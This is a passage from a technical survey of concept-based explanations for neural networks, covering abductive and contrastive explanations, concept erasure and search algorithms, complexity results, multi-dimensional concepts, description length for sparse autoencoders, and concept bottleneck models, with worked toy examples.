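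Each kind of explanation determines the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the toy example, a set without the stripes must include the crest, the berries and the belly to hit the first three contrastive explanations. A set with the stripes hits those three and needs only the crest or the berries to hit the fourth. The minimal hitting sets are therefore the three abductive explanations.

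This is because, if the set we keep shares no concept with some contrastive explanation, we can change the prediction by removing that whole explanation, so the set isn't sufficient. Conversely, if the set isn't sufficient, removing some of the concepts outside it changes the prediction, and those concepts must include a contrastive explanation that shares nothing with the set. The result goes back to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, so a full list of either kind is enough to identify the features that play no part in a prediction.

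Explanations are easy to miss without such a method, even in a tiny model. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a decision tree that predicts whether a person will read or skip an item. The person skips all long items, and skips short ones only if they are follow-ups by unknown authors. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation, but {short, known author} also guarantees that the person will read it. The contrastive explanations are {short} and {new thread, known author}, and their minimal hitting sets include both abductive explanations.

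### Three ways to erase a concept

Most of this work treats pixels or columns of a table as the features. Canizales and colleagues apply it to concepts inside image classifiers, so they must be able to remove any combination of concepts from an image's activations. They translate the activations into CLIP's space with a linear map, erase the concepts there, and translate the result back for the classifier's head to classify. They measure a concept's strength by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the concept's vector. This can be negative, so each concept in an explanation has a sign, as in "taxi (+)" or "flight (−)".

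They compare three methods of erasure. Their own, Ortho, makes the smallest change that sets the strengths of the erased concepts to zero and leaves all the others as they were. If z is the image's vector, the columns of C are the concept vectors, and t lists the desired strengths, the new vector is

r = z − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀz − t)

where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which works even if some concept vectors are combinations of others. Suppose there are two dimensions, the direction for stripes is (1, 0), the direction for the crest is (0.6, 0.8), and the image's vector is (3, 4). Measured as in Ortho's formula, by multiplying and adding, the strengths are 3 for stripes and 5 for the crest. Simply subtracting the stripes would leave (0, 4) and lower the crest to 3.2, because the two directions overlap. Ortho gives (0, 6.25), which has no stripes and keeps the crest at 5, but only by making the second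 number larger than it was.

SpLiCE rewrites the vector as a mixture of a few concept vectors, drops the ones being erased and adds up the rest. This rewriting changes the vector even when nothing is erased. In VGG19, that alone often changed the prediction, so Canizales and colleagues didn't use SpLiCE with that network. The third method, LEACE, transforms the vectors so that no linear classifier can detect the erased concept, again with the smallest possible change. It is slow because it needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts.

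All three can produce activations that no photograph would, which is one of Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion tests.

### Replacing exponentially many checks with one

Proving that two concepts out of 300 are sufficient in the strict sense would require testing all 2^298 combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the prediction matches the original, restoring an erased concept never changes it. So if two concepts preserve the prediction when all the others are erased, they also preserve it when any of the others are restored, and that single test is enough.

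The toy classifier is monotonic because its weights are positive, but adding the hooked beak, with weight −3, makes it non-monotonic. For a bird with all five features, stripes and crest pass the single test, but restoring the beak changes the prediction. The only minimal set that preserves the prediction whichever other features are restored is stripes, crest and berries, whose score never falls below 6.

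Canizales and colleagues checked the assumption on five classifiers, using Ortho. Their datasets included RIVAL10, which has photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land. For each group of images, they took up to 50 of the most common abductive explanations, restored ten random concepts one at a time, and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same.

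| Classifier | Images | Concepts in vocabulary | Prediction kept, correctly classified images | Prediction kept, misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | both datasets | 150 | 88% | too few images |
| ResNet18 | RIVAL10 | 300 | 72% | 65% |
| ResNet18 | EuroSAT | 300 | 71% | 53% |
| VGG19 | RIVAL10 | 200 | 75% | too few images |
| VGG19 | EuroSAT | 200 | 99% | 99% |

Canizales and colleagues read these figures as probabilistic support for the assumption. But the figures are averages over individual restorations, so the share of explanations that hold under every restoration could be much lower. Outside the last row, many of the "sufficient" sets preserve the prediction only when most other concepts stay erased.

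For contrastive explanations, they prove that the single test identifies the right sets even without monotonicity. If erasing only part of a set already changes the prediction, that part is a smaller contrastive set, so the larger one wasn't minimal. But the proof assumes that every smaller set is tested, and two of their three search algorithms only try dropping each concept once. Suppose they start from stripes, crest and beak in the five-feature toy. They keep the stripes, because erasing only the crest and beak leaves a score of 7, which doesn't change the prediction. They keep the crest, because erasing only the stripes and beak leaves a score of 6, which doesn't change it either. They drop the beak and return stripes and crest, although erasing the stripes alone lowers the score to 3 and changes the prediction. Violations of monotonicity can thus make contrastive explanations longer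 than necessary.

### Three search algorithms

The most direct algorithm, NaiveEnum, tests each concept alone, then every pair, then larger sets, skipping any set that contains an explanation it has already found. Canizales and colleagues stopped it at pairs. With 300 concepts, this requires up to 45,150 tests per image, and triples would add about 4.5 million.

XpEnum, an algorithm adapted from Ignatiev and colleagues, uses the hitting-set relationship to choose which sets of concepts to test. In each round, it finds a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far and tests whether that set preserves the prediction. If the set does, the algorithm shrinks it to an abductive explanation. If not, erasing all the other concepts must have changed the prediction, so the algorithm shrinks the set of erased concepts to a new contrastive explanation.

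In the four-concept toy example, XpEnum starts with the empty set, which fails because erasing all four concepts changes the prediction. The algorithm then shrinks the erased set to, say, the crest and berries. The next candidate must include at least one of those two. It might be the crest alone, which also fails and leads to a second pair, stripes and belly. Stripes and crest together include a concept from each pair, and this candidate passes. Every round produces a new explanation, so the algorithm finds all seven in seven rounds. On real images, Canizales and colleagues stopped it after 250.

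The third algorithm, XpSatEnum, looks for explanations that many images share. It pools the explanations XpEnum found for a group of images on which the network behaves the same way, such as correctly classified cars, and tests each one on all the other images in the group.

The fastest combinations, XpEnum with Ortho or SpLiCE, took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images. NaiveEnum took up to two hours with the same erasure methods, and XpSatEnum with Ortho averaged about five hours.

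### Hundreds of explanations for each image

Many images had hundreds of explanations or more. For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, XpSatEnum with Ortho found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, the same method found over 10,000 abductive explanations per image. These totals depend on the search effort, since XpEnum alone found only about 43 abductive and 8 contrastive explanations for each car.

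There were too many explanations to read, so Canizales and colleagues looked for a few that cover a whole group. An explanation covers an image if it is one of that image's explanations. They chose the explanation that covered the most images, then the one that covered the most of the remaining images, and so on. In most groups, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. In each of the four groups they discuss most fully, five or fewer were enough with at least one erasure method. "Taxi (+)" alone was an abductive explanation for 86% of the cars. For cats, the best single explanation was "milk (+)", which covered 57%.

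Full coverage is less impressive when each image has hundreds of explanations, because the chosen list needs to include only one per image. Two other results suggest that the common explanations describe something systematic. Canizales and colleagues split a group of images in half and found that the most frequent explanations in the two halves mostly overlapped. When they mixed images from different groups, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the images.

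Individual sets of one or two concepts also covered more images than individual sets of three or more. Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for large sets is unnecessary, but their procedure favours small sets. NaiveEnum tested every set of one or two concepts on every image, while the other algorithms found only some of the larger sets. Two larger sets also count as different explanations even if they differ in only one concept, so each is less likely to recur.

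### How much the sufficient sets leave unexplained

The coverage figures include only images whose prediction changes when the whole vocabulary is erased. If the prediction stays the same, the vocabulary is missing something the network relies on, and no set drawn from it can explain the image. Canizales and colleagues chose the vocabulary sizes to limit the number of such images. With 150 concepts, for example, CLIP's predictions changed for at least 75% of the RIVAL10 images under each erasure method. A result reported for "every image" can therefore still leave out up to a quarter of the photographs for a single method, and possibly more, since an image had to qualify under all the methods in use.

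Even for the remaining images, the named concepts may not fully account for the prediction. Ortho changes a vector only along the concept directions. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, so with 300 concepts at least 212 dimensions stay unchanged. "Taxi" is therefore sufficient only together with this unnamed remainder. The remainder alone doesn't preserve the prediction, because of how the images were chosen, but it may bring the score close enough that adding almost any concept would preserve it.

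For satellite images of cropland that VGG19 classified correctly, "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost" were each enough on their own to preserve the prediction for at least 86% of the images. CLIP's explanations for cropland included "fairy" and "coal". These words are unlikely to describe what the networks detect in a field. The vocabulary comes from captions of everyday photographs, so it may lack words for what matters in a satellite image, and the method then picks the nearest available direction. The linear map can also distort concepts. In a check on VGG19, translating activations into CLIP's space and back raised the measured strength of "wings" from 0.003 to 0.33. CLIP did much better on the same check, so a poor map probably doesn't fully explain "fairy".

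The choice of erasure method matters even more, because it affects whether one concept is enough to preserve a prediction such as "car". With LEACE, the searches found almost no abductive explanations. NaiveEnum found hardly any single concepts or pairs that preserved a prediction, and XpEnum usually found only contrastive explanations before it ran out of time.

Canizales and colleagues judged plausibility by having a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, label each vocabulary word as relevant or irrelevant to a group of images. They counted an explanation as fully plausible if its positive concepts were relevant and its negative ones irrelevant. More explanations were fully plausible than fully implausible, but many were mixed. The labels show whether a word fits the class, not whether people would find the explanation sensible. Neither would show that the network uses the concept.

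They also tested some contrastive explanations on the photographs, using an image generator to remove concepts such as the sea and freight around a ship. If the explanations applied to the visible scene, the predictions should have changed, but 96% of the edited images kept their predicted class. The erased concepts were still present in the activations. Canizales and colleagues infer that the encoder fills them in from context, so a ship alone can activate "sea". The direction named "sea" may instead partly represent ships. In either case, "without the sea, this would not be a ship" describes how the head responds to altered activations, though a reader could easily think it describes photographs.

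### How hard it is to find the smallest set

A faster computer would not remove the need for shortcuts. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard three questions are to answer for models with yes-or-no inputs. "Fast" in this table means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

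| Question | Weighted sum with a threshold | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient set be? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How few changes alter the prediction? | fast | fast | NP-complete |

No known algorithm always solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete because it combines two hard steps, choosing among all possible sets and checking that the chosen set preserves the prediction for all values of the other features.

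The smallest set is easy to find for a weighted sum because we can sort the concepts by weight. In the toy, we add concepts from the largest weight down until the score reaches 6, which gives stripes and crest, and no smaller set does. Removing concepts one at a time can instead end with the set of three. Many classifiers finish with a weighted sum, but the smallest set of concepts at the last layer is harder to find when there are ten classes. The set has to keep the score for "waxwing" above nine others at once, and the concepts that best rule out one class may do little to rule out another. When concept directions overlap, erasing one can also change the contributions of the rest.

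Finding a set that is nearly the smallest is also hard in general. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) covers the case closest to concept erasure, in which the other features take fixed baseline values. With n features, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a set within a factor of about √n of the smallest. For 300 features, such a set could be about 17 times the size of the smallest, so the guarantee would be useless to a reader even if an algorithm could provide it. The paper therefore proposes training networks to give short reasons in the first place.

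Relaxing the guarantee to a probability makes it harder to find a set that explains a single prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sets that preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability when the other features vary at random. Even a minimal set, let alone the smallest, is NP-hard to find for one input, because keeping an extra feature can lower the probability. Suppose half of all birds are waxwings, and that the share is 90% among birds with a crest and 10% among those without. For a waxwing whose crest doesn't show, keeping "no crest" fixed lowers the probability of "waxwing" from 50% to 10%. A procedure that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, since dropping two together might work when dropping either alone doesn't.

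The problem is easier for the whole network than for a single prediction. Bassan and colleagues average the probability over all inputs. This average is how often two random birds that match on the kept features get the same label. If half of the birds have crests, two random birds get the same label 50% of the time, while two that match on the crest get the same label 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Keeping an extra feature never lowers this average, so dropping features one by one reaches a minimal set, and does so quickly if the average is over a fixed collection of examples. If the features are also independent, adding them one by one gives a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest, whereas no bounded factor is possible for a single prediction unless P = NP.

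But one set for the whole network serves a different purpose from a short explanation of each prediction. It may have to be long, and it may not be unique. Bassan and colleagues show that the number of minimal sets for n features can grow in proportion to 2^n/√n, which is on the order of 200,000 for twenty features.

These results all describe the worst case, and real instances can be easier. Finding the smallest hitting set is also NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can manage it, and that collecting contrastive explanations and then finding their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for the smallest abductive explanation directly. The search is also smaller if the explanation must be short enough for people to read. NaiveEnum's 45,150 tests are enough to find any sufficient single concept or pair among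 300. Trying every set of four would take another 331 million tests, which are unnecessary for someone who wants at most two concepts. The worst cases matter most when even the smallest set is large, and then no concise explanation exists.

### Asking the most informative question first

Information pursuit avoids searching through sets. It treats an explanation as a series of questions about the input, such as "does the bird have white wing stripes?" At each step, it asks the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the output the most, given the answers so far:

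next question = the q that maximises I(answer to q; output | answers so far)

I is the mutual information, measured in bits. The questioning stops when the output is certain, or certain enough, and the explanation is the list of questions and answers.

Suppose each concept in the four-concept toy is present half the time, independently of the others. Seven of the sixteen combinations are waxwings, so the output starts with 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Asking about the stripes removes 0.31 bits on average, compared with 0.11 each for the crest and the berries and 0.01 for the belly, so that question comes first. If the bird has stripes, the crest and berries are equally informative, and the belly no longer matters. If it also has a crest, the score is at least 7 and two questions are enough. The average over all sixteen combinations is about 2.6 questions.

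In this example, the answers always determine the output, but the list isn't always minimal. For a bird with stripes and berries but no crest, the method checks for stripes, then perhaps a crest, then berries. The crest question is reasonable, but its answer isn't part of the minimal set. Unlike an abductive explanation, the list also depends on how common each concept is, so the same network can yield different questions for a different population of birds.

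The probabilities come from real inputs, so this method doesn't require erasing anything or feeding the head unnatural activations. However, a concept can be informative even if the network doesn't use it. In the earlier example where snow always accompanies a crest, a question about either is equally informative. This matters less when a network is trained to decide from the answers themselves, because the questions are then part of its computation.

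Estimating the probabilities is also difficult with many concepts, because most combinations of answers are rare or absent in any dataset. Looking only one question ahead can fail too. In Yeh and colleagues' odd-or-even network, no question removes any bits of uncertainty until only one relevant question is left, so until then the method gives no way to distinguish the relevant concepts from any irrelevant ones in the vocabulary.

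## What is lost as the set gets smaller

Few short explanations recover every output of a network, so researchers also need to know how much completeness they lose by dropping each concept. They can see this by plotting completeness against the number of concepts. In the toy bird classifier, with all 16 combinations equally common, someone who knows none of the concepts does best by always answering "not a waxwing", which is right for 9 combinations. Knowing about the wing stripes raises this to 13. Adding the crest leaves it at 13, then adding the berries raises it to 15, and adding the grey belly brings it to all 16.

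A curve that rises steeply and then levels off suggests that a few concepts account for most of the network's behaviour. But the horizontal axis shows only the number of concepts, and a shorter list is not always easier to understand.

One way to shorten the list of concepts is to make the rule that combines them more complex. In the toy example, a direction with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 has a different strength, from 0 to 15, for each of the sixteen combinations. A lookup table that outputs "waxwing" at strength 7 and at strengths of 10 or more recovers every output from this one concept. The model completeness error of Kůr and colleagues would be zero, because it allows any function of the concept strengths. Starting from twenty concepts, the list could still be cut to one, but the table would need about a million entries.

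### Concepts with many dimensions

Making each concept broader also shortens the list. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) define a concept as a subspace, meaning all weighted sums of a chosen set of directions. They argue that one-dimensional concepts split up what the network represents together, so an explanation needs too many of them.

Like ICE, MCD starts with a list of activations for each image position, using images of one class or of all classes. Sparse subspace clustering then expresses each list as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. Lists from the same subspace can be built from one another, so the weights indicate which lists belong together. A second algorithm uses the weights to divide the lists into groups that are strongly linked internally and weakly linked to each other. Principal component analysis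 finds the directions that span each group, and a standard estimate of the group's dimension determines how many directions to keep.

Suppose the lists are (4, 1, 0), (1, 4, 0), (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 9). The method finds a plane and a line, because (3, 3, 0) is 0.6 × (4, 1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 4, 0), and (0, 0, 9) is 9 × (0, 0, 1). K-means with two groups would put (0, 0, 1) with the three lists in the plane, because it is closer to them than to (0, 0, 9).

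MCD's clustering, like ACE's, has trouble with a patch that shows both wing stripes and a crest, because the patch's activations are a sum of points from two subspaces and lie in neither. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) object that MCD assigns such a patch to a single subspace. This affects which concepts MCD finds, but not how it describes new images using those concepts.

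For a new photograph, MCD splits the activations into one part for each concept and a remainder that is perpendicular to all of them. Multiplying each part by the class's final weights gives its contribution:

class score = sum of the concepts' contributions + contribution of the remainder + constant

The contributions are additively complete, provided that only linear steps follow the layer. But the sum would be just as exact for randomly chosen subspaces, because the remainder makes up for whatever the concepts miss. What matters is how much is left in the remainder, and Vielhaben and colleagues measure this with a completeness score:

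η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w is the list of weights for the class, and w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to every concept. In the toy classifier, the squared weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 30. The stripes alone give an η of 16/30 = 0.53. Adding the crest raises it to 0.83, and adding the berries raises it to 0.97. The crest adds 0.30 to η, although it did not increase the number of right answers.

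The two measures differ because η describes how much of the weights the concepts cover, not how many outputs they recover. If no photograph in a collection showed berries or a grey belly, the stripes and crest would recover every score exactly, but η would still be 0.83. η therefore can't be compared with the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, which depends on accuracy.

In one example with an η of 0.5, MCD used five concepts to explain a photograph of a police van. They looked like windows with livery, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The two livery concepts contributed most of the score for "police van". The part not covered by the five concepts was mostly background, and it was the only part that lowered the score.

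### Five concepts or 147

Vielhaben and colleagues measured how many concepts per class it took to reach an η of 0.5, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The network was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure. The total in this table is approximate because it is the product of the two averages.

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Appearance of the concepts |
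|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | medium broad |
| MCD with perpendicular concepts | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | one broad, the rest narrow |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | very broad |
| Principal components | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | one broad, the rest narrow |

The list of one-dimensional concepts had to be about 30 times as long as MCD's, but it used fewer dimensions in total. MCD's list is therefore shorter only if a 44-dimensional concept counts the same as a one-dimensional concept.

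The result also depends on which one-dimensional concepts are compared. Vielhaben and colleagues equate principal components with ICE, but ICE normally uses non-negative factorisation, whose parts people recognise more easily. Principal components are also computed without regard to the class. The direction of the class's own weights would reach an η of 1 as a single one-dimensional concept, even though it explains nothing.

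Vielhaben and colleagues recognise that the number of concepts can be misleading, since one concept with enough dimensions could cover everything. They therefore also measured the typical angle between two concepts of the same class, which was about 68° for MCD and 48° for the k-means version. The k-means version had the shortest list of concepts in the table, but its concepts were hard to tell apart in the example images.

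Two sets of concepts can match in count, dimensions and η and still differ in an important way. The version of MCD with perpendicular concepts matches ordinary MCD on all three. But when the researchers removed its concepts from the photographs one by one, filling the gaps with plausible background, accuracy stopped falling after the first removal. Accuracy depended almost entirely on one concept. In a photograph of a golden retriever, ordinary MCD separated the head from the fur, but this version didn't. Accuracy fell faster with ordinary MCD than with k-means or ACE.

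A broad concept is also harder to use. The contribution of a 44-dimensional concept to one class depends on only one direction within it, so a photograph can show the concept strongly even when the concept contributes little to that class. Vielhaben and colleagues produce two maps of each concept, one showing where it is present and one showing where it contributes. The average correlation between the presence map and the positive part of the contribution map was only 0.45. A reader who knows that "livery" is present still doesn't know how much it contributed to the class. A later version, HU-MCD, aims to make the concepts easier for people to recognise.

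How much a short list loses also depends on the network. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for the original ResNet-50, 0.84 for Swin-T, which has a different design, and only 0.49 for the ResNet-50 with newer training. On average over the ten classes, thirty concepts covered less of the newer ResNet-50's weights than three covered of the original's, although the two have the same architecture and the newer one is slightly more accurate.

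### Charging for the whole description

Minimum description length is one way to compare explanations whose concepts differ in number and breadth. The preferred explanation is the one that lets us send a network's activations in the shortest message to someone who already has the dictionary of concepts. The message must include the active concepts, their strengths, and corrections for any errors too large to ignore.

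Naming one entry in a dictionary of D entries takes log₂ D bits. Naming three active concepts from a dictionary of 10 takes about 10 bits (3 × 3.3), while naming two from a dictionary of 1,000 takes about 20 (2 × 10). If recording each concept's strength takes another 5 bits, the totals are 25 and 30 bits. The two-concept explanation becomes shorter only if it leaves less error to correct, or if each strength needs more than about 10 bits.

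Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. Their simplest formula is

description length ≈ number of active concepts × (bits per strength + log₂ D)

A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active for any single word or word fragment. With 7 bits per strength, describing what GPT-2 computes for that word or fragment takes about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending all 768 activations directly.

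At the other extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 fragments, so only one entry is ever active. No explanation could use fewer concepts, but naming that entry takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues multiply this by the 7 bits for the strength and give a total of 13,993 bits, but the formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006. That is still longer than the autoencoder's description, but by much less. The autoencoder also loses 7% of the variance, while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

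One experiment compared autoencoders of different sizes that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries produced small fragments of digits. Wide dictionaries with few active entries produced near-copies of whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these two, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. A person would probably choose the strokes too, but minimising the number of active concepts would have favoured the near-copies. The evidence is limited to visual inspection of entries for simple pictures, and the experiment did not test whether people understood the strokes better.

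Fel and colleagues used the same principle to choose how broad concepts should be in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Their dictionaries consist of blocks, each of which is a subspace like a concept in MCD, but several blocks can add up in the same patch. The message has four costs:

total = naming the active blocks + their coordinates + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

Broader blocks save bits on naming. Naming 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits, but if each block has three directions, naming the same 24 directions separately takes about 247. But a broader block needs more coordinates when it is active. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. For the block type with the clearest result, the description was shortest at two to four dimensions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

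That is far fewer than MCD's 44, but MCD divides a class into about five concepts, while these dictionaries have thousands of blocks. The best block size also varied by block type, and for one type it was sometimes a single dimension. Fel and colleagues note that the description length changed little near its minimum, so they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any exact number.

### Short descriptions can mix concepts

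A short message can still be hard for a person to read. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) add to the rate-distortion curve a measure of how much each dictionary entry mixes several concepts. They prove that requiring entries to mix concepts less never reduces the error or the number of active entries, and often increases one of them.

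Mixing concepts in one entry helps when they tend to appear together. Suppose a dictionary has room for two entries, and the photographs contain berries, twigs and crests. The dictionary could give berries and crests an entry each and leave out twigs, or it could combine berries and twigs in one entry and use the other for crests. Suppose 30 photographs show berries with twigs and 5 show berries without them. The first option misses the twigs in 30 photographs, while the second wrongly indicates twigs in 5. Both are wrong on any photographs with twigs but no berries. The mixed entry is therefore better whenever berries appear with twigs more often than without them.

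The exact result assumes that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, so it may not describe real networks closely. Simulations with 20 concepts showed the same three-way trade-off. If the trade-off holds more generally, a dictionary of mixed concepts will look better on a curve of error against the number of concepts than one that people can understand.

Existing scores may not reveal the problem. Mencattini and colleagues examined nine common measures of sparse autoencoders for a language model and found that none clearly changed as their theory predicts. For one type of autoencoder, the score based on automatic descriptions moved in the wrong direction in 89% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. But the theory describes the best possible autoencoder for each budget, and the comparisons used ordinary trained ones, so imperfect training could explain some of the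 results that went against it.

### One broad concept becomes several narrow ones

Larger dictionaries often split concepts into narrower ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an entry for punctuation marks that splits into entries for question marks, full stops and commas. Each mark still activates only one entry, so the explanation of a single prediction stays as short, but the number of concepts for the whole network grows. The broad concept also disappears from the dictionary, even though the network may use it.

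Splitting doesn't necessarily mean that the larger dictionary has found finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two clusters, so the true number of concepts was two. Unless the penalty for activity was strong, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better than the best dictionary of two on the combination of error and sparsity that autoencoders are trained to minimise.

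Real dictionaries seem to gain both new information and new combinations of old information as they grow. In a test on GPT-2 by Leask and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also describe, adding unmatched entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the smaller one's error by about 10%. But another autoencoder, trained on a dictionary's 49,152 entries, explained 55% of their variance by combining about four more basic components for each entry. Very small dictionaries merge concepts that tend to occur together.

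Some concepts are split into several dictionary entries because each entry can only be a single direction. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that detect curves at different angles, and a sparse autoencoder gives each range of angles its own entry. Fel and colleagues found that one 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every angle, and that position within the block represented the angle. The same part of the network can therefore count as one concept or many, depending on whether entries are blocks or single directions.

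A broad concept can also remain in the set but stop covering some of its cases. Suppose a dictionary has entries for "bird" and "waxwing", and a collection of photographs includes 20 waxwings and 60 other birds. If both entries activate on each waxwing, there are 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 activations. If the "waxwing" entry also encodes the information that this is a bird, the "bird" entry need not activate on waxwings, which leaves 80 activations and the same reconstruction. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this absorption and proves that a penalty on activity favours it in a simple two-level hierarchy like this one. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples of "bird" would not notice that waxwings were missing.

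Counting bits instead of active concepts discourages some splitting. Suppose wing stripes and a crest each appear in 10% of photographs. A dictionary could have one entry for each feature, or three entries, for stripes only, crest only, and both. The three-entry version has fewer active entries on average, because a bird with both features activates one entry instead of two. But if the features are independent, recording which entries are active takes 0.95 bits per photograph with three entries and 0.94 with two, so minimum description length slightly favours the two separate concepts.

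If 9% of photographs show both features, the three-entry version takes only 0.60 bits, and splitting scores better under the criterion. This is efficient, but it creates a combined entry for "stripes with a crest" when a person might prefer to keep the two concepts separate.

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging concepts in a hierarchy, so that the message encodes whether an image shows a bird only after encoding that it shows an animal. If half of all images show animals and half of those show birds, this takes 1.5 bits per image on average, compared with 1.62 for encoding "bird" and "other animal" separately. Matryoshka autoencoders also keep broad concepts alongside narrow ones, by training nested dictionaries and requiring the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations by themselves. Shi and colleagues point out that the training imposes this hierarchy, so finding it in the dictionary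 is not evidence that the network uses it.

### Where to stop

Researchers who want a single explanation must choose a point on the curve. Vielhaben and colleagues usually stop at an η of 0.5, which assumes that covering half of the squared weights is enough for every class and network. The original ResNet-50 would reach this target with three concepts or fewer. In the toy example, the stripes alone exceed it, although relying on them gives the wrong answer for three of the sixteen combinations.

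MCD can also set the number of concepts by finding the largest gap in the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links between activations. This works well if the activations fall into clearly separate groups. But the rule ignores the output, so it could split the background into several concepts and leave a decisive feature inside a larger group.

A target based on performance is closer to what users need. *ReCBM* (2026), a paper on concept bottleneck models, looks for a small set of concepts that retains a chosen share of the full model's accuracy, both on the task and in recognising the concepts. It reports the set's size for several targets, so readers can see the trade-off between size and accuracy. It also selects sets for individual classes, using only images of that class. However, accuracy on waxwing images alone doesn't show whether the model, using that set, would also call other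 birds waxwings.

Another common choice is to stop where the curve flattens, as in Kumar and Ahuja's rule for their two errors. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a bird dataset with 312 labelled concepts. Most earlier work used 112 concepts selected by people. An automatic selection of 80 for the whole model performed within 0.6% of those 112, so using 32 fewer concepts made little difference. But later concepts can still matter after a flat stretch. In the toy, the curve is flat between one concept and two, then rises again.

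Minimum description length still requires a choice of how much error to allow, although it seems to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure, the user sets this tolerance, trains several autoencoders that meet it, rounds their concept strengths as coarsely as it permits, and picks the autoencoder with the shortest description. This assumes that bits fairly measure a reader's effort. It also treats the dictionary as a fixed number of bits that becomes negligible over a large dataset, whereas a person who wants to understand ten photographs has to learn the concepts first.

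Fel and colleagues base the tolerance on what the activations are used for. They made DINOv3's activations less and less precise and measured how well simple models could still use them. Performance at classifying images and outlining objects hardly dropped until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only up to a loss of about 10%, so an explanation may be detailed enough for one task but not for another.

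## Training networks to decide from a few concepts

Searching a trained network for a small set of concepts that explains its behaviour can fail because no such set exists. The alternative is to train a network that must decide from named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the encoder turns a photograph into a list of concept scores, usually between 0 and 1, and the head computes the answer from those scores alone. The full list therefore accounts completely for the answer. It is less certain how many concepts each decision uses and whether each score measures the concept it is named after.

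### Predicting the concepts first

Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, trained these models on examples labelled with both concepts and answers. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the three training procedures:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the head separately learns to predict the answer from the true labels.
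- In sequential training, the head learns from the scores that the trained encoder produces, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the answer). If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary network, and nothing ties its middle layer to the concept names.

People can correct such a model while it is running. If the encoder misses a crest, someone can set the crest's score to 1, and the head recalculates the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. If accuracy rises as people correct more concepts, that is evidence that the model uses them as experts would.

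Concept labels are expensive, so later methods generate them. A language model lists concepts for each class, and a vision model estimates which of them each photograph shows. Some of these concepts, such as "loud music", can't appear in a photograph. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses an object detector to look for each concept and drops those the detector never finds.

### A sparse final layer

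The head is usually a weighted sum for each class, and with hundreds of concepts every one of them could have some weight. To prevent this, researchers add a penalty on the weights. The head in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* minimises

error in the answer + λ × (0.99 × sum of absolute weights + 0.005 × sum of squared weights)

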